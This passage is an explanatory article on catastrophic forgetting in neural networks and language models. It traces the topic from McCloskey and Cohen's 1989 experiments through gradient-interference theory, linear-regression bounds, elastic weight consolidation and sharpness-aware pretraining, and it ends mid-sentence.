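# Catastrophic forgetting and the persistence of pretraining in language models

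## Training in stages and the discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on old tasks when a neural network trains on new data without the old. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference", a name many writers still use. It remains a central problem in continual learning, the study of systems that learn bit by bit from a changing stream of data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that the human brain learns this way naturally, while artificial networks tend to lose old material quickly and drastically.

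Catastrophic forgetting is relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their developers train them in stages, on one kind of data after another. Training in roughly this way made McCloskey and Cohen's small networks forget.

### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits a unit in the next layer. The network in McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment had 2,600 of these weights, while a large language model has billions.

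The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In pretraining, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.7, and 1% gives about 4.6.

Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. A procedure known as backpropagation works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the opposite direction:

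new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. The loss in this formula covers only the examples in the current batch, so earlier examples do not contribute to the step unless someone puts them back in.

The network represents each input as a pattern of activity across its "hidden" units, which lie between the input and the output. According to the textbook chapter *Learning useful representations*, the purpose of these representations is to re-encode an event's features in a form that allows more correct predictions. They are usually distributed, meaning that many units take part in each representation and each unit takes part in many representations.

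### The three stages of a language model's training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a broad corpus that includes web pages, books and code. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and many writing styles. After this stage, the model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

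Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate examples of good replies (supervised training), or they let it produce its own replies and make the ones that score well more likely (reinforcement learning). Later fine-tuning is a third stage, which trains the finished assistant on new data. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune an assistant on its own records. Researchers also use this stage to test what a model retains from earlier training.

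The stages differ enormously in size. The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and weights of its OLMo 2 models in late 2024, so the quantities are public. The version with 13 billion weights was pretrained on about five trillion tokens. Its supervised post-training used a little under a million example conversations. If each conversation averaged a thousand tokens, the model saw roughly one token of supervised post-training for every five thousand of pretraining. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, and developers have since put much more computing power into it, so the gap is probably smaller in newer models. Later fine-tuning often uses even less data, sometimes only a few hundred examples.

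### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks, which psychologists called connectionist networks, could serve as models of human memory. Most researchers at the time trained a network on all items concurrently, in random order. People seldom learn that way. A child learns some sums before others, so McCloskey and Cohen taught a network its sums in sequence.

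*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a problem had its own twelve input units, and the other four marked the operation, such as addition or multiplication. Half of the output units gave the tens column of the answer and half gave the ones column. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, and the pattern shifted along by one unit for the next digit up, so the codes for 3 and 4 shared two units.

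The network first learned the 17 "ones facts", from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Training continued until every output unit came within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. Then the 17 "twos facts", from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2, replaced the ones facts as the training set. Two sums, 1+2 and 2+1, belonged to both sets. McCloskey and Cohen kept testing the ones facts during this second phase without training on them.

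Accuracy on the ones facts collapsed almost at once. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that it fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) reports that it fell to 20% within the first five trials and 1% after five more, with no correct answers by the fifteenth.

Hetherington and Seidenberg replicated the result by rebuilding the network with the same settings, removing the overlap between the two sets so that each held 16 sums, and averaging over five runs. They counted an answer as correct if the output pattern was closer to the right sum than to any other. The network got all 16 ones facts right before training on the twos began, 8.6 on average after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five.

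### Word lists and recognition memory

Forgetting alone would not have troubled psychologists, since people forget too, so McCloskey and Cohen ran a second experiment that they could compare with human data. It followed a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, which *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) summarises. In that study, people learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", until they made no mistakes. They then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Once they were more than 90% correct on the second list, they could still recall about half of the first.

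A network did far worse on the same task. After very little training on the second list, it lost nearly all of the first, even though its input included a signal for which list to recall. In McLaren's illustration, a network that receives "dax" with the signal for list one outputs "keen", the adjective from list two.

McCloskey and Cohen's network was large enough to hold both lists, since it reached 100% on both when training alternated between them. Weights that solved both tasks therefore existed, but training on one list and then the other failed to find them. McCloskey and Cohen also tried different numbers of hidden units and learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the forgetting enough to matter.

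Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, extended the finding to recognition memory, which is tested by having a person study items one after another and later tell them apart from new ones. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce each item at their output after passing it through a hidden layer. He treated a good reproduction as a sign that the network had been trained on the item.

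Ratcliff found rapid forgetting of well-learned items, as McCloskey and Cohen had. He also found a new problem. The networks' ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones declined or fluctuated as learning went on, whereas people improve with study. A plausible reason is that a network with enough practice at copying its input becomes good at copying anything, including items it has never seen. Ratcliff altered the networks in several ways and tried several variants of the model, but none solved the two problems. He limited his conclusion to models of human memory and to tasks in which the information is not all available during learning. Staged training is one such task.

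### Why shared weights explain it

In hindsight, the result looks almost inevitable. A network of this kind stores all its facts in the same set of weights, so any training step that improves one answer can disturb the others.

In the addition network, the inputs 1+3 and 2+3 activate nearly the same units, because the second digit and the plus sign are identical and the codes for 1 and 2 each have only one active unit that the other lacks. When a gradient step teaches the network that 2+3 makes 5, it strengthens connections from the shared units towards the answer 5. The next time the input is 1+3, most of the same connections carry activity, so the output drifts from 4 towards 5. Concurrent training would soon correct this drift by presenting 1+3 again, but sequential training leaves it uncorrected because 1+3 is no longer in the training set.

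Researchers had known about this effect in general terms, but its severity surprised them. In a passage that French quotes, McCloskey and Cohen called disruption of old knowledge a recognised feature of such networks that people sometimes described as "mild and/or readily avoided".

French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise to new inputs and cope with damaged ones. A lookup table with a separate entry for every sum could add 2+3 without losing 1+3, but it could not answer a sum that nobody had entered.

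### How complete the loss is, and replay

A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold traces of the right one in its weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for such traces by measuring whether relearning was faster than learning for the first time, a method that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory in the nineteenth century. They trained a network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes through the mixture and to 97.5% after five.

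That rebound is weak evidence by itself, because over those first five passes the network did about as well on the threes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones, and in a control run a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily. Some information about the ones had therefore survived. French adds that later work found cases of catastrophic forgetting that were not "shallow" in this way, so a network that fails a test may or may not have kept some of the information.

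Schoolchildren's exercises mix old sums with new. Hetherington and Seidenberg imitated this by phasing new sets in while phasing old ones out, over five stages of ten passes each. The ones facts appeared in the first four stages and then stopped. After 35 further passes and 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still got 11.8 of its 13 ones facts right, or 91%.

This is an early case of what researchers now call replay, which means mixing old training data into new training to prevent forgetting. The brain may do something similar. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the hippocampus stores new memories first and then helps to reinstate them, which would let the rest of the brain absorb them gradually alongside older ones. Replay in language models requires the old training data,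 which a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually does not have.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

French calls catastrophic forgetting a radical form of the problem of how to stay sensitive to new input without letting it disrupt the old, which any model of memory faces. The usual name for this problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma, comes from the work of Stephen Grossberg, a brain theorist at Boston University. Grossberg's 1984 article, *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, centers on the dilemma and refers back to papers of his from 1978. He summarized the goal as "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". A system must be stable enough to resist changes in its surroundings that don't affect its success, and plastic enough to adapt quickly to those that do.

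Grossberg took his examples from perception. Adults who put on prisms that turn the scene upside down rapidly adapt their sense of where to reach for a visible object, though that sense normally seems fixed. If the memory behind this skill can change so fast, something must stop it from changing in response to every passing signal. Grossberg argued that only the system as a whole can do this, because a single cell cannot tell a meaningful signal from noise. A weight in an ordinary neural network has much the same limitation, since gradient descent adjusts it to reduce the current loss whether or not the change destroys something worth keeping.

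Later researchers often describe a stability-plasticity trade-off, because measures that protect old learning tend to slow new learning. In the extreme case, freezing every weight would prevent forgetting but would also prevent the network from learning anything new.

Pretraining in language models often proves more durable than later training, although these results suggest the opposite. Post-training changes the same weights and often includes little or none of the pretraining data, so we would expect the latest training to govern the model's behaviour and the earliest to be the most easily lost. In practice, much of what a model learned in pretraining survives post-training, and when somebody fine-tunes the finished assistant on new data, the behaviour it learned in post-training can fade while older, pretrained behaviour returns.

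## Interference: how learning one thing damages another

The drift in the addition network's answer to 1+3 is a case of interference, in which a weight update made for one example changes the model's answers to others. A short calculation gives the size and direction of the change, which can be helpful or harmful. For linear models, the simplest kind of network, researchers have extended this calculation to the end of training and can predict fairly precisely when the latest training will override earlier training.

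### The gradient-overlap rule

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on old data and g_new the gradient on new data. A gradient step on the new data alone changes the weights by −η × g_new, where η is the learning rate.

To find the effect on the old loss, multiply each weight's change by the slope of the old loss for that weight, then add up the results. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up gives their inner product, which mathematicians write with a dot. So:

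change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Suppose a model has two weights, g_old is (1, 0) and η is 0.1. There are three cases:

- **Opposed gradients.** If g_new is (−2, 1), the inner product is −2 and the old loss rises by about 0.2.
- **Orthogonal gradients.** If g_new is (0, 3), the inner product is zero and the old loss stays about the same, however large the step's effect on the new task.
- **Aligned gradients.** If g_new is (2, 1), the old loss falls by about 0.2, so practice on the new task doubles as practice on the old one.

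The rule is approximate because the slopes change as the weights move. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves a bound of this form for networks that output probabilities, as language models do. The bound has one term that grows with the step size and another, reflecting the curvature of the loss, that grows with the square of the step size.

A linear model makes the inner product easier to interpret. Its output is w · x, the inner product of its weights w and the input x. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one example is the error (output minus target) times the input, and therefore:

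g_old · g_new = (old error) × (new error) × (x_old · x_new)

Training on a new task can damage an old one that the model has just learned perfectly, even though the rule predicts no damage when the old error is zero. If the two tasks' inputs overlap, the first step on the new task changes the model's answers on the old one, which creates a small error. From the second step on, the two tasks' gradients oppose each other and the damage builds up.

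### The rule in language models

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a direct test of the rule. The experiment trained language models on questions they had answered incorrectly and measured forgetting on questions they had answered correctly. Some of the known questions had gradients that opposed those of the training questions. Forgetting occurred mainly in the third of these with the strongest opposition, and much less in the third with the weakest.

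In practice, a training step seldom follows the current gradient alone. Adam, a very widely used training method, moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The rule still applies, but with the step that Adam actually takes:

change in old loss ≈ g_old · (change in weights)

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models to label the sentiment of a text and then to label the topic of a news story. In 13 of their 18 runs, they recomputed the inner products between gradients at every step. Summed over each run, the current gradient tended to keep the old answers likely in all 13, while the stored gradients tended to make them less likely. The harm came mainly from older gradients of the new task. Clearing the stored gradients partway through training had mixed immediate effects,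 but it lowered the final loss on the old task in longer runs. Comparing only the current gradients of the two tasks could therefore give the wrong sign for the interference.

They also split the old loss into confusion among the old answers and leakage of probability to words outside the old answer set. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In three runs of one model, accuracy on the old task dropped to zero, yet the model still gave the right old label a higher probability than the wrong one on 63% to 81% of texts. The models were small and trained on the new task for only 128 steps, so the balance between leakage and confusion may differ in larger models.

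### Fitting a task is a projection

The rule describes one step, but training takes thousands. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out which weights a linear model ends up with when it trains on each task until its error reaches zero. They assumed that the model has more weights than each task has independent inputs, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the task perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the setting closest to where it started.

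Moving to the nearest point of a flat set is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. For a task with a single input x and target y, the result is:

new weights = old weights + x × (y − old output) / (x · x)

A task with many inputs needs a matrix version of the same formula, but the main consequences are the same. After training, the model fits the latest task exactly, whatever it learned before. Training moves the weights only along x or, with several inputs, along combinations of them (their span). Any component of the weights at right angles to the span stays the same, so the model's answer to an old input at right angles to every new input doesn't change.

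The formula includes the old weights but not how they were learned. In this theory, more pretraining does not by itself protect against forgetting, so a model that learned a fact from a million examples forgets it as readily as a model that learned it from ten.

### How bad forgetting can get

To bound forgetting, Evron and colleagues also assumed that one setting of the weights fits all the tasks. They measured forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, and scaled the problem so that this error lies between 0 and 1.

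With two tasks, the model forgets nothing, whatever the targets, if and only if each pair of matched directions in the two tasks' inputs either coincides or is at right angles. Training on the second task doesn't affect what the model learned from the first along directions at right angles, and it only repeats what the model learned along directions that coincide, since one setting of the weights fits both tasks.

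Forgetting can be much worse in longer sequences. If the model sees each task once and an adversary chooses the order, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the number of tasks grows. The gap below 1 shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of tasks. In the sequence that Evron and colleagues constructed, each task differs only slightly from the one before, so the difference between the weights and the common solution hardly shrinks, but its direction slowly turns. By the end, it points in a direction to which most of the earlier tasks are fully sensitive. This result describes the worst case, not how often such sequences occur.

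Repeating tasks reduces forgetting. If T tasks (three or more) recur in a fixed cycle, forgetting is at most T²/√k after k rounds of training, once the model has been through more than T cycles. Training on tasks in random order also helps. The 2022 bound for random order shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but it grows with the number of weights, so it is useless for very large models. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) found a bound that does not depend on model size and shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of k. They also proved that random order alone is enough in a long sequence, even if no task repeats. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) gives a further guarantee for tasks drawn at random, and its framework covers some classification problems as well as regression.

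These guarantees offer little reassurance about language models. Pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning usually happen once each and in a fixed order, so the theorem for arbitrary orders is the relevant one. The assumption of a common solution is also doubtful. As the 2025 paper notes, it excludes tasks that contradict each other, and developers often use post-training to make a model answer differently from before.

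### Why half-similar tasks can be the worst

One might guess that very different tasks interfere most. For two tasks with a common solution and a single angle θ between them, the 2022 theory gives a different answer. After the model has learned each task once, forgetting is at most:

½ × cos²θ × sin²θ

This is 0.125 at 45 degrees, but only about 0.015 at 10 or 80 degrees. We can picture each task as a line on a sheet of paper, where the points on the line are the weights that fit the task. The two lines cross at the common solution. After the first task, the weights sit somewhere on line one, and the second task moves them to the nearest point on line two. If the lines almost coincide, that point is still very near line one. If they are perpendicular, that point is the crossing, so nothing is lost. At 45 degrees, the move takes the weights well away from line one and still leaves them far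 from the crossing.

Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity depends on model size, though. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks with the same targets, where the second task's inputs are a random rotation of the first's. They calculated expected forgetting for the worst possible first task, with α as the fraction of the input space that the rotation affects. If the model has far more weights than the task needs, forgetting is about α²(1−α)², which peaks when α is one half. If it has only just enough weights, forgetting is about 2α, so it is greatest when the tasks are most dissimilar.

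Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so a complete rotation does little harm. In a space with few dimensions, random directions often meet at intermediate angles. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks that classified handwritten digits. They made the second task by shuffling a square of pixels in the middle of each 28-by-28 image. Networks with layers of 400 units forgot most when the square was roughly 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, this peak was less pronounced, and complete shuffling caused about as much forgetting as partial shuffling.

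So far, the old and new tasks have agreed wherever they overlap. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, dropped this condition by varying the similarity of the inputs, a, separately from the similarity of the outputs that go with them, b. For a linear network with unlimited data and random tasks governed by a small number of hidden variables, average retention of the first task is:

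1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

A score of 1 means perfect retention, and 0 means no better than before any training. When the outputs agree (b = 1), retention is lowest at a = ½, where it is about 0.94. When the inputs are the same (a = 1), retention is 2b − 1. With unrelated outputs (b = 0) it drops to −1, much worse than before training, because the network now produces the second task's outputs for the first task's inputs. When the inputs are unrelated (a = 0), retention is perfect whatever the outputs.

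The word-list experiment, which paired old syllables with new adjectives, comes close to the conditions where this formula predicts the most interference. So does any post-training that teaches a model to respond in a new way to a kind of text it has often seen. Intermediate similarity causes the most interference only when the two tasks agree.

These results are for linear models, but Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) also found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar in two-layer networks that learn their own internal features (*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*). Their networks had a separate output layer for each task, so the new task could not overwrite the old output weights, and all the forgetting came from changes to the shared first layer.

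### What extra weights buy

If random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, bigger models should forget less. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) proves a version of this for two linear tasks related by a random rotation of the whole input space. If each task has n training examples and the model has p weights, then with high probability, training on the second task raises the error on the first by at most about 66 × √(n/p) times the error of an untrained model, plus a term for noise in the inputs. The theorem requires p to be at least 17 times n, and n to be at least the number of hidden variables behind the data.

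The constant 66 makes this bound so loose that it drops below the error of an untrained model only when weights outnumber examples by more than about 4,400 to one. The direction of the effect was still clear in experiments with networks trained on ten versions of the digit task, each with differently shuffled pixels. Widening the layers from 400 units to 3,600 recovered a significant fraction of the accuracy that specialised methods against forgetting can save.

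Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for the average case. In their model, the inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and each task has its own true weights, so tasks may contradict each other. They measured error on fresh data. Write s for n/p, the number of examples per weight. For two tasks without noise, where the model has at least two more weights than examples, expected forgetting is:

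s × |w₂ − w₁|² − s(1 − s) × |w₁|²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the true weights of the two tasks, and the bars denote length. Forgetting grows with the difference between the tasks and is negative when they are identical, since training on the second is then further training on the first. With more than two tasks, a greater difference between tasks can reduce forgetting. This happens in one case with four tasks when the first two are made less alike, and Lin and colleagues saw the same effect in a network trained on handwritten digits.

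According to this formula, forgetting approaches zero as the model grows. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. With 50 examples, forgetting is 0.75 for a model with 100 weights and only about 0.05 for one with 1,000. But the larger model's error after the first task is still 0.95, compared with 1 for an untrained model, so it has learned almost nothing to forget. Goldfarb and colleagues object to the limit for this reason. In their own model, where the first task is learnable at any size, extra weights do not remove forgetting completely. At α = ½, worst-case forgetting settles at 0.0625.

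Pretraining may already have used up much of a large language model's capacity, so the model may not be in the safe range of these results even though it has many more weights than a typical fine-tuning set has examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset can be close to saturation, and so might be unable to absorb new information without overwriting some of the old. The risk probably depends mainly on how many directions pretraining left free, which is hard to measure.

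### Three weights, three stages

A model with three weights is enough to show how the theory applies to staged training, including how old behaviour can come back. The numbers are illustrative, and all errors below are sums of squared errors.

Pretraining teaches the model to answer 1 to each of three inputs: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The weights become (1,1,1). Post-training then teaches it to answer −1 to the third input. The projection formula changes only the third weight, which gives (1,1,−1). The model now answers −1 to the third input but still answers 1 to the other two, because those answers don't depend on the third weight.

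Later fine-tuning uses the input (0,1,1), which appeared in neither stage, with target 2. The pretrained weights would have produced the correct output, since 1 + 1 = 2, but the post-trained weights produce 1 − 1 = 0. The smallest weight change that corrects this error adds 1 to both the second and third weights, which gives (1,2,0). The table compares this choice of fine-tuning data with three others.

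| Stage | Weights | Pretraining error | Post-training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | (1,1,1) | 0 | 4 |
| After post-training | (1,1,−1) | 4 | 0 |
| Then fine-tuning on (0,1,1), target 2 | (1,2,0) | 2 | 1 |
| Or on (1,0,0), target 1 | (1,1,−1) | 4 | 0 |
| Or on (0,1,1), target 0 | (1,1,−1) | 4 | 0 |
| Or on (0,1,1), target −2 | (1,0,−2) | 10 | 1 |

With target 2, fine-tuning produces reversion. The post-training error rises from 0 to 1 while the pretraining error falls from 4 to 2, even though the fine-tuning data include no pretraining example. The gradient-overlap rule predicts this fall in pretraining error. With the half-squared loss, the gradients at the start of fine-tuning are (0,0,−2) on the pretraining data and (0,−2,−2) on the new example. Their inner product is 4, which is positive, so they are aligned.

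The other rows show that reversion needs an input that overlaps with the post-training input and a target that moves the model back towards pretraining. The input (1,0,0) with target 1 agrees with pretraining but doesn't overlap with anything that post-training changed. The model already gives the right answer, so its weights don't change. The input (0,1,1) does overlap with the post-training input, but with target 0 the post-trained model is again already right. With target −2, the model loses some of its post-training without moving back towards pretraining, and the pretraining error rises to 10. In this example, any target between 0 and 4 lowers the pretraining error, and 2, the pretrained model's answer, lowers it most.

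This happens because fine-tuning projects the model's weights onto a flat set, which brings them closer to every member of that set unless they don't move. The pretrained weights belong to the set if they fit the fine-tuning data. In this example, the squared distance from (1,1,1) falls from 4 to 2. Individual answers can still get worse, and the model's reply to (0,1,0) was right before fine-tuning but wrong afterwards. If pretraining had used a much larger version of that input, the total pretraining error would have gone up.

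One example moves the model only halfway back to its pretrained weights. A second example, (0,1,−1) with target 0, would restore them exactly, still without any replay, because only (1,1,1) fits both examples and leaves the first weight unchanged.

The theory therefore predicts that the latest training determines the model's behavior on the inputs its data cover, and that on other inputs the model keeps whatever it learned last. Pretrained behavior can survive because post-training covers so few kinds of input. Fine-tuning can return the model to its pretrained behavior only if the fine-tuning data overlap with what post-training changed and agree with pretraining. Ordinary text, such as a hospital's records, might well meet both conditions, since a pretrained model already predicts it fairly well.

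But the theory gives pretraining no special status. Fine-tuning data that agreed with post-training would strengthen it, and if pretraining and post-training swapped places, the model would revert to the assistant's behaviour. A general tendency to return to pretraining would need an explanation outside these equations, such as a systematic resemblance between fine-tuning and pretraining data.

### From linear models to deep networks

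Unlike training a linear model, training a deep network changes its features, the internal quantities from which it computes its answers. When the features barely change, which researchers call the lazy regime, the network behaves almost like a linear model and the projection theory still applies. In the rich regime, the features change substantially and the theory may not apply.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, found that in both regimes, for two tasks with squared error, the rate of forgetting depends on the old errors, the new errors and the overlap between gradients, as in the theory. In the rich regime, however, that overlap keeps changing during training, so the final outcome can't be predicted from the starting point as it can in a linear model.

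In experiments that varied how strongly an image classifier's features change, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only below the threshold, which suggests that the theorems about extra weights apply only there.

Pretrained models may be less prone to forgetting. When each task contained many classes of image, the features learned in the first task were also useful for later ones, and beyond a certain point the network hardly changed them. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect and describe the network as effectively lazy after its first task. If large language models behave the same way, linear theory should describe their fine-tuning better than their pretraining, but these experiments did not include language models.

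In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested language models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. They used a common method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights. For each fact, they measured the margin by which the model scored the right answer above its strongest rival. A linear approximation predicted how small changes to the weights would affect this margin, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting, all based on the same approximation, failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation. When they used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, the effects of a small change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

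Ruscio and colleagues had more success because they recomputed the gradients at every step. The rule then captured most of the large jumps in old loss that they sampled. It seems to be reliable for the next step but not for a whole run. The three-weight example is therefore more useful for identifying the kind of fine-tuning data that could cause reversion than for estimating how much reversion to expect.

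## Stability and plasticity: how far later training moves a model

Post-training may move the weights too little to overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, which would be the simplest way to reconcile forgetting theory with the durability of pretraining. Post-training uses far less data and usually a lower learning rate, so the weights should stay close to their pretrained values. Whether they stay close enough depends on how much damage a weight change of a given size does.

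### Distance and curvature

The gradient-overlap rule predicts almost no damage here, because the slopes of the pretraining loss are close to zero by the end of pretraining. What matters is curvature, the rate at which those slopes change as the weights move. If Δ lists the changes in the weights, then near a minimum:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The Hessian, H, has an entry for every pair of weights, giving how much the loss's slope with respect to one weight changes per unit change in the other. The expression ΔᵀHΔ multiplies each entry by the changes in its two weights and adds up the results. For a move in a given direction, the estimate is ½ × curvature × distance².

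A displacement of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 where it is 1. Doubling the displacement quadruples the increase. In a language model, the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 39% when the loss rises by 0.5, and by about 0.5% when it rises by 0.005.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this estimate to argue that networks forget less if they first settle in a flat region of the loss. They trained small networks on two versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Some runs used settings that favour flat regions, such as a high learning rate that then decays. Using these settings on the first task reduced forgetting of that task more than using them on the second. Forgetting was 19.4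 on their scale when neither task used the settings, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did and 1.6 when both did.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned the same estimate into a training method, elastic weight consolidation, which became widely known after its journal publication in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

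total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (current weight − old weight)²

λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and F estimates the old loss's curvature for each weight. F comes from the Fisher information, an average of squared slopes that matches the curvature near a minimum and takes much less computation. The penalty acts like springs that pull the weights toward their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task.

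Suppose a new task requires two weights to change by a total of 1, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by 0.5, which raises the old loss by about 12.6. Putting nearly all of the change on the second weight raises it by only 0.5. A penalty that pulled both weights equally strongly toward their old values would have to stop the model after only a fifth of the distance to the new target to keep the increase that small.

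Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this difference in networks that learned several shuffled versions of the digit task. An equal penalty on changes to every weight reduced forgetting but left too little capacity for the next task, while elastic weight consolidation let the network learn the new task well and keep the old one. They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). With plain gradient descent, the total score across the ten games never reached 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned to play several.

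The method still reduces plasticity somewhat. In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the new loss and λ set to 1, the model stops about halfway to the new target. With a smaller λ, it moves further, but the old loss rises more. Each additional task adds its own penalty, so the weights become harder to move. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found much less forgetting on the digit tasks but slightly worse learning of new ones.

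### Pretraining for a flatter minimum

Elastic weight consolidation controls where later training moves the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead modifies pretraining so that later weight changes do less harm. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, which takes a small step that raises the loss, measures the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training away from weights around which the loss rises steeply.

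Researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and music. They compared forgetting between models that had learned the new data equally well. Fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, an 80% reduction.

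Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining and shortening the final phase, when the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting and took less compute. If the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started, so training can't settle in minima that sharp. Letting the learning rate fall over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

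Sharpness-aware minimization roughly doubles the computation per step, so for a larger test Watts and colleagues used it only in a late phase of training. They took an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with this method on 50 billion more. Before fine-tuning, its benchmark average was slightly lower than that of a model trained in the standard way (42.9 against 43.2). But it lost less performance than the standard model after fine-tuning: 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with instruction data. It also lost 40% less when they compressed its weights to four bits each. Fine-tuning on music caused no less forgetting than in the standard model, which they could not explain.

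They also checked the curvature estimate by computing ½ΔᵀHΔ for the actual fine-tuning updates of the 60-million-weight models. It usually overestimated the damage, especially with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. The sharpness-aware models forgot less because curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower, not because they moved a shorter distance.

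### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Longer pretraining can make a model more easily damaged by fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report cases of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and call it catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned intermediate versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, roughly level with a version pretrained on half as many tokens. They did not see this decline in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

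To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of equal size to the weights. The noise raised the loss more in models pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining at first improved the model faster than it increased this sensitivity, but past a certain point the model was worse after the noise or fine-tuning than if pretraining had stopped earlier.

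They also proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. When the network learns a new pattern of strength σ, its loss after random noise changes by at least:

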